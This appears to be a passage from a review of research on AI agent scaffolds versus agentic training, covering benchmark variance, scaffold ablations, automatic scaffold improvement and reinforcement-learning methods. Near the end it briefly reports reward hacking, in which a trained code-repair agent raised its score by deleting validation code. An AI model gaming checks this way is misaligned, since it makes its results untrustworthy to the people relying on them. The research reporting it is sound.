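| Scores | Models | Scaffolds | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, three closely matched models | 3% | 88% | 10% |
| Starace, Level 2, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 | 5% | 62% | 33% |
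| Starace, Level 2, all five models | 75% | 13% | 13% |
| Liu and Han, hard set, the two DeepSeek models, GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview | 57% | 2% | 42% |
| Liu and Han, larger set, four models of very different strength | 94% | 2% | 4% |

In Starace's results, adding Haiku and Sonnet to the three leading models raises the share of variance explained by the model from 5% to 75%, even though the scaffolds stay the same. A claim such as "the scaffold explains most of the variance" is therefore meaningless unless we know which models and scaffolds were compared.

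The shares also include chance variation, which affects small task sets most. On Liu and Han's hard set, variation between reruns would by itself produce a scaffold share at least as large as the 2% in the table, and it accounts for part of the interaction.

On Agents' Last Exam, a recent benchmark that Liu and Han cite, scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. Comparing these ranges calls for similar caution, because twelve results usually span a wider range than five even when the underlying spread is the same. For normally distributed scores, the range is about 1.4 times as wide. After that correction, the spread across models is still about 2.4 times the spread across scaffolds. Most combinations of model and scaffold ran only once, so variation between runs inflates both ranges, and the scaffold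 range proportionally more.

The fourth row of the table is the fairest test of Zhang and colleagues' thesis, because the tasks are long and the four models are of roughly similar strength (they solved between 43% and 53% of the hard tasks on average). By the measure Zhang and colleagues proposed, the average variance across models was more than twice the average variance across scaffolds, which is the kind of result they said would count against their thesis. It comes from only 45 tasks and three well-developed scaffolds, so it doesn't refute the thesis for scaffolds in general. But it means that, among good coding scaffolds, the choice of model can matter more than the choice of scaffold, even when the models are fairly close in strength.

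## Do strong models still need an elaborate scaffold?

Comparing finished scaffolds shows which one scores higher, but not which of its parts raised the score. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested the parts one at a time on machine-learning engineering, in which an agent has to turn a dataset into a working prediction program. Scaffolds for this work had become especially elaborate, with search trees, populations of competing programs and teams of specialised agents.

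### Adding one part at a time

Most of the experiments used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on 29 of MLE-bench's 75 Kaggle competitions. Every agent had the same hardware, including one graphics processor, and no access to its test scores. The researchers recorded each agent's medal rate and its percentile, the share of human entries it beat.

The study first compared two ways for a model to spend up to six hours on a competition. In the chat version, the model receives the task and a summary of the data and replies with a complete program. The scaffold runs the program and, if it crashes, sends the error back for the model to fix. In the agent version, the model can open files, run commands and debug before submitting anything. This direct access had by far the largest effect in the study, and it helped even Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model than GLM 5.2.

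The next step added search, using a scaffold that ran a series of agent sessions over 24 hours and selected which earlier program each new session should improve. One rule (chain) always selected the latest program, another (greedy) selected the best so far, and a third (UCB1) balanced good programs against little-explored ones. A fourth arrangement ran independent sessions and kept the best result. No two of the four arrangements differed significantly on either measure.

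One step after direct access did help, when the researchers removed the search rules. Their agent, Malena, works in one session for the full 24 hours, and the scaffold only prompts the model to continue whenever it stops early. Malena also has tools for registering submissions, checking the time and hardware, and running jobs in the background. It won medals in 59.4% of runs, between 6.6 and 11.9 percentage points more than the four search arrangements, and all four differences were significant.

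The percentiles suggest where the advantage came from. Each agent produced several submissions and chose the one that scored best on its own validation data.

| Arrangement | Percentile of the chosen submission | Percentile of the best submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One long session (Malena) | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| Independent sessions | 64.2 | 71.0 |

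The independent sessions found submissions as good as Malena's but were much worse at picking them out. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that each session set aside different validation data, so scores were not comparable across sessions. A single session scores all its attempts the same way. They did not test this explanation directly, but in a shorter experiment, giving all sessions a common starting program and validation method cut the points lost to poor selection from 5.4 to 2.0. This change also made the best submissions worse, so the final result did not improve.

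Adding more agents didn't help either. On 14 competitions of intermediate difficulty, a single Malena session won medals in 55.7% of runs. The rate was 45.2% when the session was encouraged to delegate to subagents and 52.4% with three independent sessions in parallel, but neither difference was significant. When the three parallel sessions could also send each other messages, the rate fell to 33.3%, which was significantly worse. This drop looks like the coordination failures of other multi-agent systems. Competition for hardware doesn't explain it, because the parallel sessions without messages also shared one machine.

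Some smaller parts did matter. Removing the tools for background jobs and for checking time and hardware lowered the medal rate by 8.9 points. Removing only the job tools did not measurably lower it, so the agent probably needed to be able to check the time. Yet automatic reminders of the elapsed time lowered the rate by 10.6 points. Extra scaffolding was more useful in short sessions. Six additions together, including a search tool for pretrained models and stricter validation instructions, raised the medal rate of six-hour sessions from 36.8% to 41.8%, a significant gain.

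### One session against four specialised scaffolds

Brilliantov and colleagues also ran Malena against four published scaffolds for machine-learning engineering:

- MLEvolve grows a tree of programs through separate model calls, without giving the model tools.
- Arbor has a coordinator that keeps a tree of ideas and an executor that tests them.
- AiScientist runs one main conversation that can start subagents and keeps logs of its work.
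- ScienceFlow manages exploratory workers, which may run in parallel.

Each agent had 24 hours for each of 30 competitions. The table gives medal rates, with average percentiles in brackets. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not report.

| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% (72.8) | 60.0% (68.5) | 52.2% (64.2) | 50.0% (63.9) | – |
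| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% (69.7) | 45.8% (59.3) | 47.1% (61.4) | 39.2% (54.3) | 24.4% (47.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% (58.5) | 50.0% (61.2) | 45.6% (59.1) | 26.7% (42.5) | 34.4% (50.0) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% (32.4) | – | 20.0% (33.0) | 22.2% (42.9) | – |

With GLM 5.2, Malena had a significantly higher percentile and medal rate than all four scaffolds. With Kimi K3, its percentile was significantly higher than those of the three scaffolds tested, but its medal rate was significantly higher only than MLEvolve's. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor and AiScientist scored slightly higher than Malena, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Only Gemma did significantly better with a specialised scaffold, MLEvolve, which raised its percentile by 10.5 points, although the difference in medal rates could be due to chance.

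MLEvolve's weak results with the larger models partly repeat the first experiment, because MLEvolve does not let the model work with files and commands directly. Arbor and AiScientist do, and they came closer to Malena with two of the three larger models. Poor selection among its submissions also hurt MLEvolve. With Kimi K3, it produced a medal-winning submission in 63.3% of runs, almost as often as Malena (65.6%), but often selected a different one.

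The trajectories show how Malena managed without a hand-built search. In a competition to identify individual whales from photographs, it settled early on a two-stage program that turned each photograph into a list of numbers and then looked for the most similar known whales. After the first 17 of the 80 snapshots the researchers saved of its work, it kept this design and improved individual parts, such as by trying another image model or a different threshold for declaring a whale new. It could reuse its data-handling code and trained models throughout, which is harder in a scaffold that generates separate candidate programs.

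Malena is the researchers' own system, so they may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals, but they also fixed faults in the other scaffolds and tested alternative settings. For example, with DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum reasoning effort, MLEvolve won no medals on a ten-competition subset, because long reasoning in each of its many calls used up the time. At medium effort it won medals in 25% of runs, and the main comparison used that setting.

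NatureBench asks agents to beat results published in Nature journals. On 40 of its research problems, Malena with GLM 5.2 beat the published results 21.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% for AiScientist and 10.8% for MLEvolve. With Kimi K3, Malena and AiScientist both scored about 27%.

With GLM 5.2, model calls cost about $12 per run for Malena, the plain session, and $2 for AiScientist, because Malena kept resending one very long conversation. The 24 hours of GPU time cost another $24 to $85, so the difference in the total bill was proportionally smaller.

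### Has training replaced the scaffold?

Brilliantov and colleagues propose an explanation under the heading "Post-training ate the harness". Developers increasingly train models in a coding-agent loop and reward them for planning, running and debugging over many turns. A model trained this way may have learned to decide what to try next, recover from a failed step and judge when a result is good enough, so a scaffold that directs the same work would add little.

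If so, the benefit of direct access to files and execution should depend more on a model's agentic training than on its size. The researchers compared preview and final versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro. They say the final versions come from comparable base models but had much more coding-agent training. The previews did only slightly better with direct access than in the chat version. The final versions did clearly better with it, though they gained less than GLM 5.2.

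This comparison holds more constant than a comparison between different companies' models, but it is not a controlled test. As with DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 in Roig's tests, other parts of the training may have changed at the same time. There are also only two pairs of models, both from one developer. (The paper's list of model files adds some doubt, since it gives a dated file as the final version of V4 Pro but as the preview of V4 Flash. This is probably a slip in the list.)

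A larger problem is that, while the comparison suggests training taught the models to make better use of tools, it doesn't show that they stopped benefiting from search trees or coordinators. Testing that would mean running both the preview and the final model in an elaborate scaffold and in a plain session, then checking whether the elaborate scaffold's advantage is smaller with the final model. The researchers ran the four specialised scaffolds with only one DeepSeek model.

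Gemma's better percentile with MLEvolve fits the hypothesis, but Gemma is also smaller than the other models and has a shorter context window, which could hurt its performance in a 24-hour session. On GAIA, the strongest Anthropic model in Starace's experiment gained the most from a change of scaffold, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in the value of scaffolds. The researchers themselves present the hypothesis as a motivation for future work and do not claim to have established it.

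### Cheaper and smaller models

A developer can also give the agent better specifications and checks without changing the agent loop. Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, tested this by having OpenAI's Codex agent build a product search service for an online shop's customers. All agents received a detailed brief, and half also received examples, formal specifications of the service's interfaces, and tools that tested their code as they wrote it. Jain ran 178 acceptance tests on each finished service and counted a run as successful only if it passed them all.

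GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all ten runs without the additions and all ten with them. The additions raised its average token use from 1.1 million to 11.3 million and its cost from $0.41 to $2.68 per run. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in three of ten runs without the additions and all ten with them. With the additions, Luna cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without them.

Luna's improvement is very unlikely to be luck, since a difference that large would occur about 0.3% of the time if the additions had no effect. Part of the gain may have come from the extra information in the specifications, because Jain added them together with the tests. The result for Sol is less informative, because an agent with a true success rate of 74% would still pass ten times in a row about 5% of the time. The task was also too easy for Sol to show any benefit, and the checks might have caught errors on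 a harder one.

Models small enough to run on a laptop seem to need even more help. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models with one to nine billion weights. When the model signals that it has finished, the scaffold checks the working directory and does not end the run if, for example, a required file is missing. A Gemma model with about two billion weights scored 0.821 out of 1 in this scaffold, compared with 0.271 in the best of three other scaffolds.

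The difference came largely from tasks that the small model abandoned. In the other three scaffolds, it stopped within two minutes in 53 of 54 runs, although it had at least 90 minutes, and 31 of those runs scored zero. In a separate experiment with 18 new tasks, Wang and Huang switched off five of Mingbird's six completion checks. The average score fell by 0.152, and putting the same instruction in the prompt did not make up for the drop. This is better evidence for the checks than the comparison of whole scaffolds, because the rival scaffolds were mostly built for large cloud models and other operating systems.

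A strong model usually keeps working and inspects its results without checks from the scaffold. With a small model, the scaffold has to make up for skills the model lacks, and a few lines of code that test for a missing file can do this reliably.

### How far a simple loop can go

Elaborate structure does not seem essential for coding agents, since in one study a simple loop rarely scored below the results that developers publish for their own models. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, built the loop at Amazon and ran models from seven families on four coding benchmarks, five times each. Of the 66 combinations of model and benchmark with a published score, the loop's result was statistically compatible with that score in 44, higher in 17 and lower in 5.

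"Compatible" means that the published score fell within the loop's 95% confidence interval. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, that interval would be about four points either way if attempts were independent. The loop may therefore have done slightly worse in some of the 61 combinations counted as successes. Four of the five shortfalls came on SWE-bench Pro, where agents could find later versions of the code, including fixes, in the public test environment. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this leak inflates some scores by up to 6.9%.

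The loop has simple control flow, but its developers adapted it carefully to the models. It cuts long outputs in the middle and keeps the end, where test results usually appear. The editing tool rejects an edit that matches several places in a file and explains the problem. GPT models edit through a patch format that suits them, while one Grok model works better without line numbers. A prompt to make 50 or more tool calls encouraged Claude to check its assumptions, but it led Gemini and Grok to make empty calls until they reached the number.

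So a plain loop can match published scores if its tools and messages suit the model. The result doesn't show that every hundred-line loop would do as well, or that more structure couldn't improve the scores.

Developing a scaffold further may barely improve its results on a familiar benchmark. Brilliantov and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 35 releases of software-engineering scaffolds, in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues held the model fixed and found no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench. Such a comparison could miss small gains, and new releases often add features that a benchmark of bug fixes does not measure.

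### Scaffolds that improve automatically

The main evidence on the other side comes from programs that rewrite scaffolds. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, started with GPT-5.4 in a minimal scaffold whose only tool was the command line, and improved it over ten rounds on Terminal-Bench 2. Each round had four steps:

1. The agent attempts every task at least twice.
2. A second agent reads the trajectories and reports why attempts failed or succeeded.
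3. A third agent edits the scaffold's prompts, tools, memory or control code, and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break.
4. The next round tests those predictions, and the program reverses edits that did not help.

With GPT-5.4, improvements to the minimal starting scaffold raised its success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, while OpenAI's own Codex scaffold scored 71.9% with the same model. Even before the improvements, the minimal scaffold beat two human-designed scaffolds, OpenCode (47.2%) and Terminus-2 (62.9%), so more structure did not always mean a higher score.

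Lin and colleagues then tested each type of change separately in the original scaffold. The new memory, which contained 12 lessons about situations that agents often mishandle, raised the score to 75.3%. New tools raised it to 73.0% and new control code to 71.9%, while the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. The three separate gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the 7.3 points gained with the complete scaffold. The researchers attribute this to overlap, since several of the changes made the agent check its work again before finishing.

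The headline gain is probably too large, because Lin and colleagues ran one campaign and reported the version that scored best on the tasks used to improve it. If outcome consistency is 0.55, the value that matched the typical spread on SWE-bench Verified, a score from two attempts at each of 89 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The best of ten equally good scaffolds would then score about 4 points above their true average by chance. A more consistent agent or more attempts would reduce this effect but not remove it.

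### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used different tasks to improve the scaffold and to score it. The researchers ran a version of the same method on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected edition of the benchmark, chose the best scaffold on 10 others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average change was zero, with Claude Opus 4.6 gaining 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gaining nothing and GPT-5.4 mini losing 1.4.

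The test was small, with two runs of 34 tasks for each of three models. Under the same assumption about consistency, the average change has a standard error of about 3 points, so a real gain of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Wang and colleagues also switched off a part of the original method that collects useful techniques from public coding agents, because they thought it imported solutions already tuned to the benchmark. Their result is therefore evidence against the method without that part, but not necessarily against the full method.

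They also asked whether the computing effort could have been put to better use. Without access to the tests, the improved scaffolds averaged 67.4% across the three models, slightly below the original scaffold's 68.2%. Five attempts in the original scaffold, with the model choosing its best answer, averaged 72.3%. For a developer with one task to finish, repeated attempts were the better choice. Improving the scaffold could still be worthwhile over many tasks, because the developer does it once and can reuse the result, but only if the improvement carries over to later tasks.

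Lin and colleagues' own scaffold transferred unevenly. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 75.6% of tasks, compared with 75.2% for the starting scaffold, while using 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2, three other models gained between 5.1 and 10.1 points. The changes therefore helped more than one model, but the tasks were the same, so this result doesn't show that the changes help on unfamiliar tasks.

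Later methods try to prevent this kind of overfitting. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reject any edit that mentions a particular task or a private name in its code. They raised GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified from 54% to 66% in five rounds and report that the gains carried over to new tasks and other models. Lin and colleagues' minimal scaffold scored 75.2% with the same model on the full benchmark, far above the 54% starting score here, so the tasks or settings must have differed, and the two gains are not comparable.

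*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for transferable gains. Its method compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task to derive advice, which the scaffold gives the agent when a similar situation arises. One piece of advice is for the agent to check the task's requirements again after its tests have passed. Xia and colleagues derived the advice from 100 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then froze the scaffold and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 coding tasks, running each version three times.

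They made 12 comparisons, using three models in minimal and native scaffolds. All 12 showed gains, which ranged from 1.1 to 7.9 points and averaged 3.5. At the consistency assumed above, each gain has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so most would be unconvincing alone, but chance is unlikely to explain 12 gains out of 12. Automatically improved scaffolds can therefore help on new tasks, but by about half as much as the original 7.3 points suggested.

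### Why strong models have less to gain

Xia and colleagues also give a simple reason why improving a scaffold becomes harder as its agent gets better. Suppose an agent solves a share *p* of tasks. A change to the scaffold rescues a share *r* of the failures and spoils a share *q* of the successes. The score changes by

Δ = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pq*

which is positive only if *q* is less than *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*. For an agent that solves half its tasks, a change is worthwhile if it rescues a larger share of failures than the share of successes it spoils. For one that solves 90%, rescuing 18% of failures adds 1.8 points, and spoiling just 2% of successes cancels the gain. This holds however the model acquired its skill, so a scaffold can lose its value for strong models even if training has not taught them to do the scaffold's particular job.

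Automatic methods are also worst at handling harmful side effects. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the agent that edited the scaffold predicted about half of the tasks that the next version would newly solve, but only 11% of those it would newly fail. On DeepSWE, Xia and colleagues found that a rival method, Meta-Harness, gained 12.7 points from attempts that went from failing to passing and lost 16.8 from attempts that went from passing to failing. Their own method gained 13.0 and lost 9.7. Some of these outcomes would have changed in a rerun with the same scaffold, but the comparison suggests that their method's advantage came more from causing fewer new failures than from fixing more old ones.

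The models in these 12 comparisons were strong, but not the leading models of late 2026. The best of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved 73.2% of DeepSWE in a minimal scaffold, close to the 74.0% published for GPT-6 Astra, and still gained 3.2 points. So a strong model can have room to improve. But none of these studies has shown a gain on new tasks for the strongest models available.

Scaffolds have more room to improve results on unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, in which the agent has to discover the rules by playing. The score reflects how much of a game the agent completes and how efficiently it plays compared with people. In a specialised scaffold that stayed fixed, the model scored 43.3, about the same as in plain Claude Code (44.3). When it could write notes, tools and instructions for itself during the game, it scored 77.5. These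 additions raised its score in 19 games and lowered it in 4.

GPT-5.6 Terra also improved, from 21.1 to 38.2. Unlike Claude, it had already gained a lot from the fixed specialised scaffold, since it scored only 4.6 in plain Codex. One of the tools the models wrote compared successive images of the game to find what had changed. A developer could not easily have prepared such tools for each game in advance, but the models wrote them after seeing what the task required.

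## What does training for agentic tasks change?

Brilliantov and colleagues suggested that models now learn during training to do the planning and debugging that scaffolds used to direct. Open training projects can test this directly because they measure the same model before and after training. Several also count how often the agent checks its work or recovers from a mistake.

### From tasks to imitation

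Agentic training needs thousands of tasks that a program can grade. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), about two coding models built by the AI company Poolside, describes one way to make these tasks. Poolside starts with commits, which are recorded changes to public code repositories. From each commit it takes the code, a problem statement, and tests that stay hidden from the agent. It keeps a task only if the programmer's original change passes the tests and an empty answer fails them, so an agent can't earn a reward by doing nothing. This check and filters for quality and popularity reduce about 236,000 commits to between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks.

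A stronger model, the teacher, then attempts such tasks in sandboxes, isolated containers where it can run commands safely. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an open-source project from Microsoft Research and two universities, trains agents for coding, web browsing and office work. For coding, it collected 107,185 trajectories from two teachers' sandboxed attempts at 19,287 tasks.

SFT trains the student model to assign higher probability to the teacher's reasoning and tool calls in each trajectory. The tool outputs stay in the context, but the student isn't trained to predict them, since the scaffold will supply them in real use. Most projects keep only the successful trajectories, so the student trains mainly on situations that a competent teacher got into and gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

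### Reinforcement learning from groups of attempts

RL supplies that practice. The student makes several attempts at the same task, each in a fresh sandbox, and the hidden tests score the results. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, its advantage is

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − group mean) / group standard deviation

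Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the actions in the two passing runs more likely and those in the six failing runs less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A success counts for more when it is rarer, so if only one of the eight attempts passes, its advantage rises to +2.65.

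If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to training. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of eight has mixed results with probability 1 − *p*<sup>8</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>. That is 90% when *p* is 0.25 but 15% when *p* is 0.02, so most of the computation on very hard tasks is wasted.

Peng and colleagues ran their SFT model eight times on each candidate task and kept the roughly 2,000 tasks it solved one to four times. During RL, they generated sixteen attempts per task and trained on eight of them, aiming to include three to five successes.

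### One reward at the end of a long run

The trajectories in Orchard's coding dataset average about 47 turns and 21,000 tokens. A run of that length gets a single pass or fail, and GRPO applies the same advantage to everything the model wrote during it. If the agent finds the faulty function but then writes a bad fix, training discourages the search along with the fix. Training also encourages the agent to ignore tests if it ignores a failing one and happens to pass anyway. These errors tend to average out because useful actions should appear more often in successful runs, but this takes many runs, and each one is slow and expensive.

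Partial credit gives the model more specific feedback. Peng and colleagues took training data from failed trajectories, which most projects discard before SFT. They gave the teacher model the outcome of each run and had it estimate, at key steps, the probability *V* that the agent would succeed from there. The credit for a step is the change in this estimate, *V*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − *V*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>), and the student imitates only the stretches where the credit is at least 0.05. In most of these stretches, the agent explores the code and locates the problem. Adding them to 32,000 successful trajectories raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.3% to 61.2%, a gain small enough that it could be ordinary variation between runs.

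They also tried two kinds of partial credit in RL. In one, a stronger model scores each token of the student's own attempts by how likely the stronger model would have been to write that token. In the other, a judge model reads the whole trajectory and scores it on seven criteria. Six of the criteria, which carry 85% of the weight, cover how well the agent tested its work.

The experiments started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified. RL with balanced groups and a pass-or-fail reward brought it to 69.1%, token-level feedback to 69.3% and the judge to 69.7%, all averaged over three test runs. If single runs have the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.2. The gain of roughly 8 points from RL is far larger than test noise, but the differences between the three kinds of reward are too small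 to rank them. Token-level feedback needed fewer attempts per task to reach its score.

### What imitation and reinforcement learning each add

The main Orchard coding agent started from an older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. In mini-SWE-agent, it solved 64.3% of SWE-bench Verified after SFT and 67.5% after RL. Peng and colleagues compare these figures with 22.0% for the original model, but that score comes from another scaffold, OpenHands. The SFT model solved 62.1% in OpenHands, so SFT added about 40 points within the same scaffold.

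Much of this gain needed little data. With only 512 training trajectories, the model scored between 44% and 50%, depending on how the researchers chose them. It was probably learning how to work in the agent loop, for example how to format a tool call, inspect the code before editing and submit a patch. It likely knew enough about code already, since 512 examples could hardly have taught it to program.

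RL helps a model more when it starts from a suitable point. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), SFT raised a coding model's pass@1 from 31.9% to 35.2%, and RL then raised it to 43.0%. The same RL without SFT reached only 35.9%. One likely reason is that a model that can already finish some tasks produces more groups of attempts with both successes and failures, which RL can learn from.

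Too much imitation may make later RL less effective, however. After SFT on 512 trajectories, RL raised Orchard's score on coding tasks in other programming languages from 22.0% to 28.7%. After SFT on the full dataset, the same kind of RL slightly lowered the score on those tasks, though it still improved results on Python tasks similar to the ones used in RL. Peng and colleagues think that heavy imitation reduces the variety in the model's behaviour, which gives RL less to build on.

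Training can also make an agent more consistent. *LEGO-RL* (2026) tracked a coding agent on its training tasks over one RL run. Between the first and last third of the run, the share of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 83.2% to 87.9%, and the share it solved all eight times rose from 28.3% to 39.4%. The trained agent still solved nearly half of the tasks in some attempts but not others.

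Orchard's office assistant, which handles jobs such as sorting email, improved in a similar way. The share of tasks it completed in all three attempts rose from 14.3% to 22.4% with SFT and to 31.7% with RL. This gain may not fully carry over to unfamiliar work, because the researchers derived some training tasks from the test benchmark.

### Agents that use a screen

Qin and colleagues published early results for trained agents in January 2025. They trained two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen-2-VL on about 50 billion tokens, including descriptions of screenshots and recorded sequences of actions. They then ran the resulting model, UI-TARS, on hundreds of virtual machines and used its better runs as training data for the next round. Annotators also marked mistakes in its runs and supplied the correct actions, which were used to train the model to favour the corrections over the mistakes.

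The larger version scored 46.6% on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, against 34.5% for GPT-4o, a general model of the kind GUI frameworks used. On OSWorld, which covers desktop tasks, it scored 24.6% against 22.0% for Anthropic's Claude. The OSWorld result is weak evidence against hand-built frameworks because the paper classes Claude's computer-use system as an end-to-end model.

Later results come from three benchmarks in which agents carry out tasks on live websites. The table shows success rates Peng and colleagues report for their own browser agent and others.

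| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before Orchard training | 49.0% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 38.1% |
| Same model after SFT | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| Same model after SFT and RL | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Its teacher, Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.1% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 61.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 66.4% | 31.3% | 11.6% | 36.4% |
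| GPT-5, with marks drawn on the screenshots | 90.6% | 57.7% | 49.1% | 65.8% |
| Google's Gemini computer-use preview | 88.6% | 57.3% | 62.0% | 69.3% |

The Orchard agent has 4 billion parameters and was trained on only 412 teacher trajectories and 2,198 RL tasks. It beat its 235-billion-parameter teacher on all three benchmarks, though after imitation alone it was 9 points behind the teacher on average. RL can help a student outperform its teacher because it rewards any behaviour that succeeds, including behaviour the teacher rarely showed. The teacher is a general model that had no RL in this browser loop, so with the same training it might have outscored the student again.

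Some of the student's gain could also come from learning to satisfy a judge. GPT-4.1 judged whether runs succeeded during training, and a language model also judged the final tests.

The comparison with other companies' agents is rougher because their scores come from earlier papers, the websites may have changed since, and most of the agents could take 100 steps instead of 30. But GPT-5, a general model with a simple visual aid from its scaffold, averaged 29 points more than UI-TARS-1.5. Training a small model to use a screen was not enough to make it better than a much stronger general model.

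### Which behaviours change

Several teams have counted specific behaviours in trajectories. *LEGO-RL*, *CodeMidas* (2026) and *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) report on coding agents. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) includes programs in Dafny, a language with a verifier that checks by proof whether a program meets its specification. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained an assistant for everyday office tasks. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding model with nine billion weights.

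The table compares behaviour before RL, or early in it, with behaviour after or late in it.

| Behaviour | Before or early | After or late | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rereads a file it has edited | 73.6% of runs | 98.1% | *LEGO-RL* |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% of runs | 93.6% | *LEGO-RL* |
| Test runs per trajectory | 2.87 | 1.58 | Tang and colleagues |
| Reading and search calls before the first edit | 27.2 | 40.1 | *CodeMidas* |
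| Tries again after a rejected first submission | 87.6% of cases | 99.4% | *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* |
| Succeeds after a rejected first submission | 38.2% of cases | 53.7% | *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* |
| Solves the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% | *LEGO-RL* |
| Malformed tool calls | 1.07% of calls | 0.15% | *LEGO-RL* |
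| General shell commands | 22.6% of calls | 13.9% | *OpenForgeRL* |
| Ends with an explicit finish | 88.3% of runs | 91.9% | *LEGO-RL* |
| Median steps per task on DeepSWE | 150 | 98 | *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* |

The results on checking conflict only partly. Rereading and exploration increased, and more of the agents in *LEGO-RL* ran the test suite at least once. Tang and colleagues found that the total number of test runs fell by 45% under plain RL. An agent that always tests once could produce both results. But the drop is worrying, because a pass-or-fail reward credits checking only when it changes the outcome, and each test uses up part of a limited run. Tang and colleagues had only one training run of each kind and don't claim to know the cause.

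Recovery from errors improved most where the feedback was exact. The Dafny verifier rejects a faulty program, and the agent can submit another. Late in training, more of the agent's first submissions passed (66.9%, up from 52.8%), so the remaining failures were probably harder on average, yet it fixed a larger share of them. These gains imply that its overall success rate rose from about 71% to 85%. Ordinary coding agents have to work out what an error means, and their recovery improved by only 2.9 points. *OpenForgeRL* also found some improvement, but recovery remained the weakest of the abilities it measured. It suggests that models may need dedicated training data for recovery, such as the annotated mistakes that Qin and colleagues used for UI-TARS. These results make it less certain that RL alone gave DeepSeek V3.1 its steadiness in Roig's tests.

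Training improves how agents call tools. Malformed calls fell from one in 93 to about one in 670, which would prevent many failures like that of the Granite model that never found its missing brace. Training also shifts the choice of tools towards whatever the training tasks reward. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), about 80% of the training data concerned dependencies, the outside packages that a program needs. Before RL, the agent used a range of tools to find, read and edit files. Afterwards, 71% of its calls built and validated the code and 14% upgraded a dependency. This suits the training tasks but might work poorly for other repairs. With longer training, the agent raised its score by deleting validation code, a case of reward hacking.

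Trained agents also seem to get better at judging when to stop. The Dafny agent almost never gave up after one rejection, while agents on long coding tasks finished in fewer steps. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* reports that the trained model more often implemented the whole specification and protected features that already worked. However, the paper concentrates on tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed, which favours the trained model.

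### Moving a scaffold's help into the weights

If training can take over a scaffold's work, a model should be able to practise with the scaffold's help and then do without it. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on three kinds of task: editing spreadsheets, operating several simulated apps (AppWorld), and working out which chemicals would react to form a given product. Their method has four steps:

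1. A program repeatedly revises a specialised scaffold for each kind of task, adding tools, rules, instructions and notes.
2. The student model works in a minimal scaffold with only a command line. Before each of its actions runs, GPT-5.6 Sol reviews it using guidance from the specialised scaffold. It approves sound actions and replaces bad ones with the smallest correction that works at the command line.
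3. The student learns from the resulting trajectories through SFT.
4. The researchers remove the reviewer and the specialised scaffold, and test the student in the minimal scaffold.

| Model and scaffold | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
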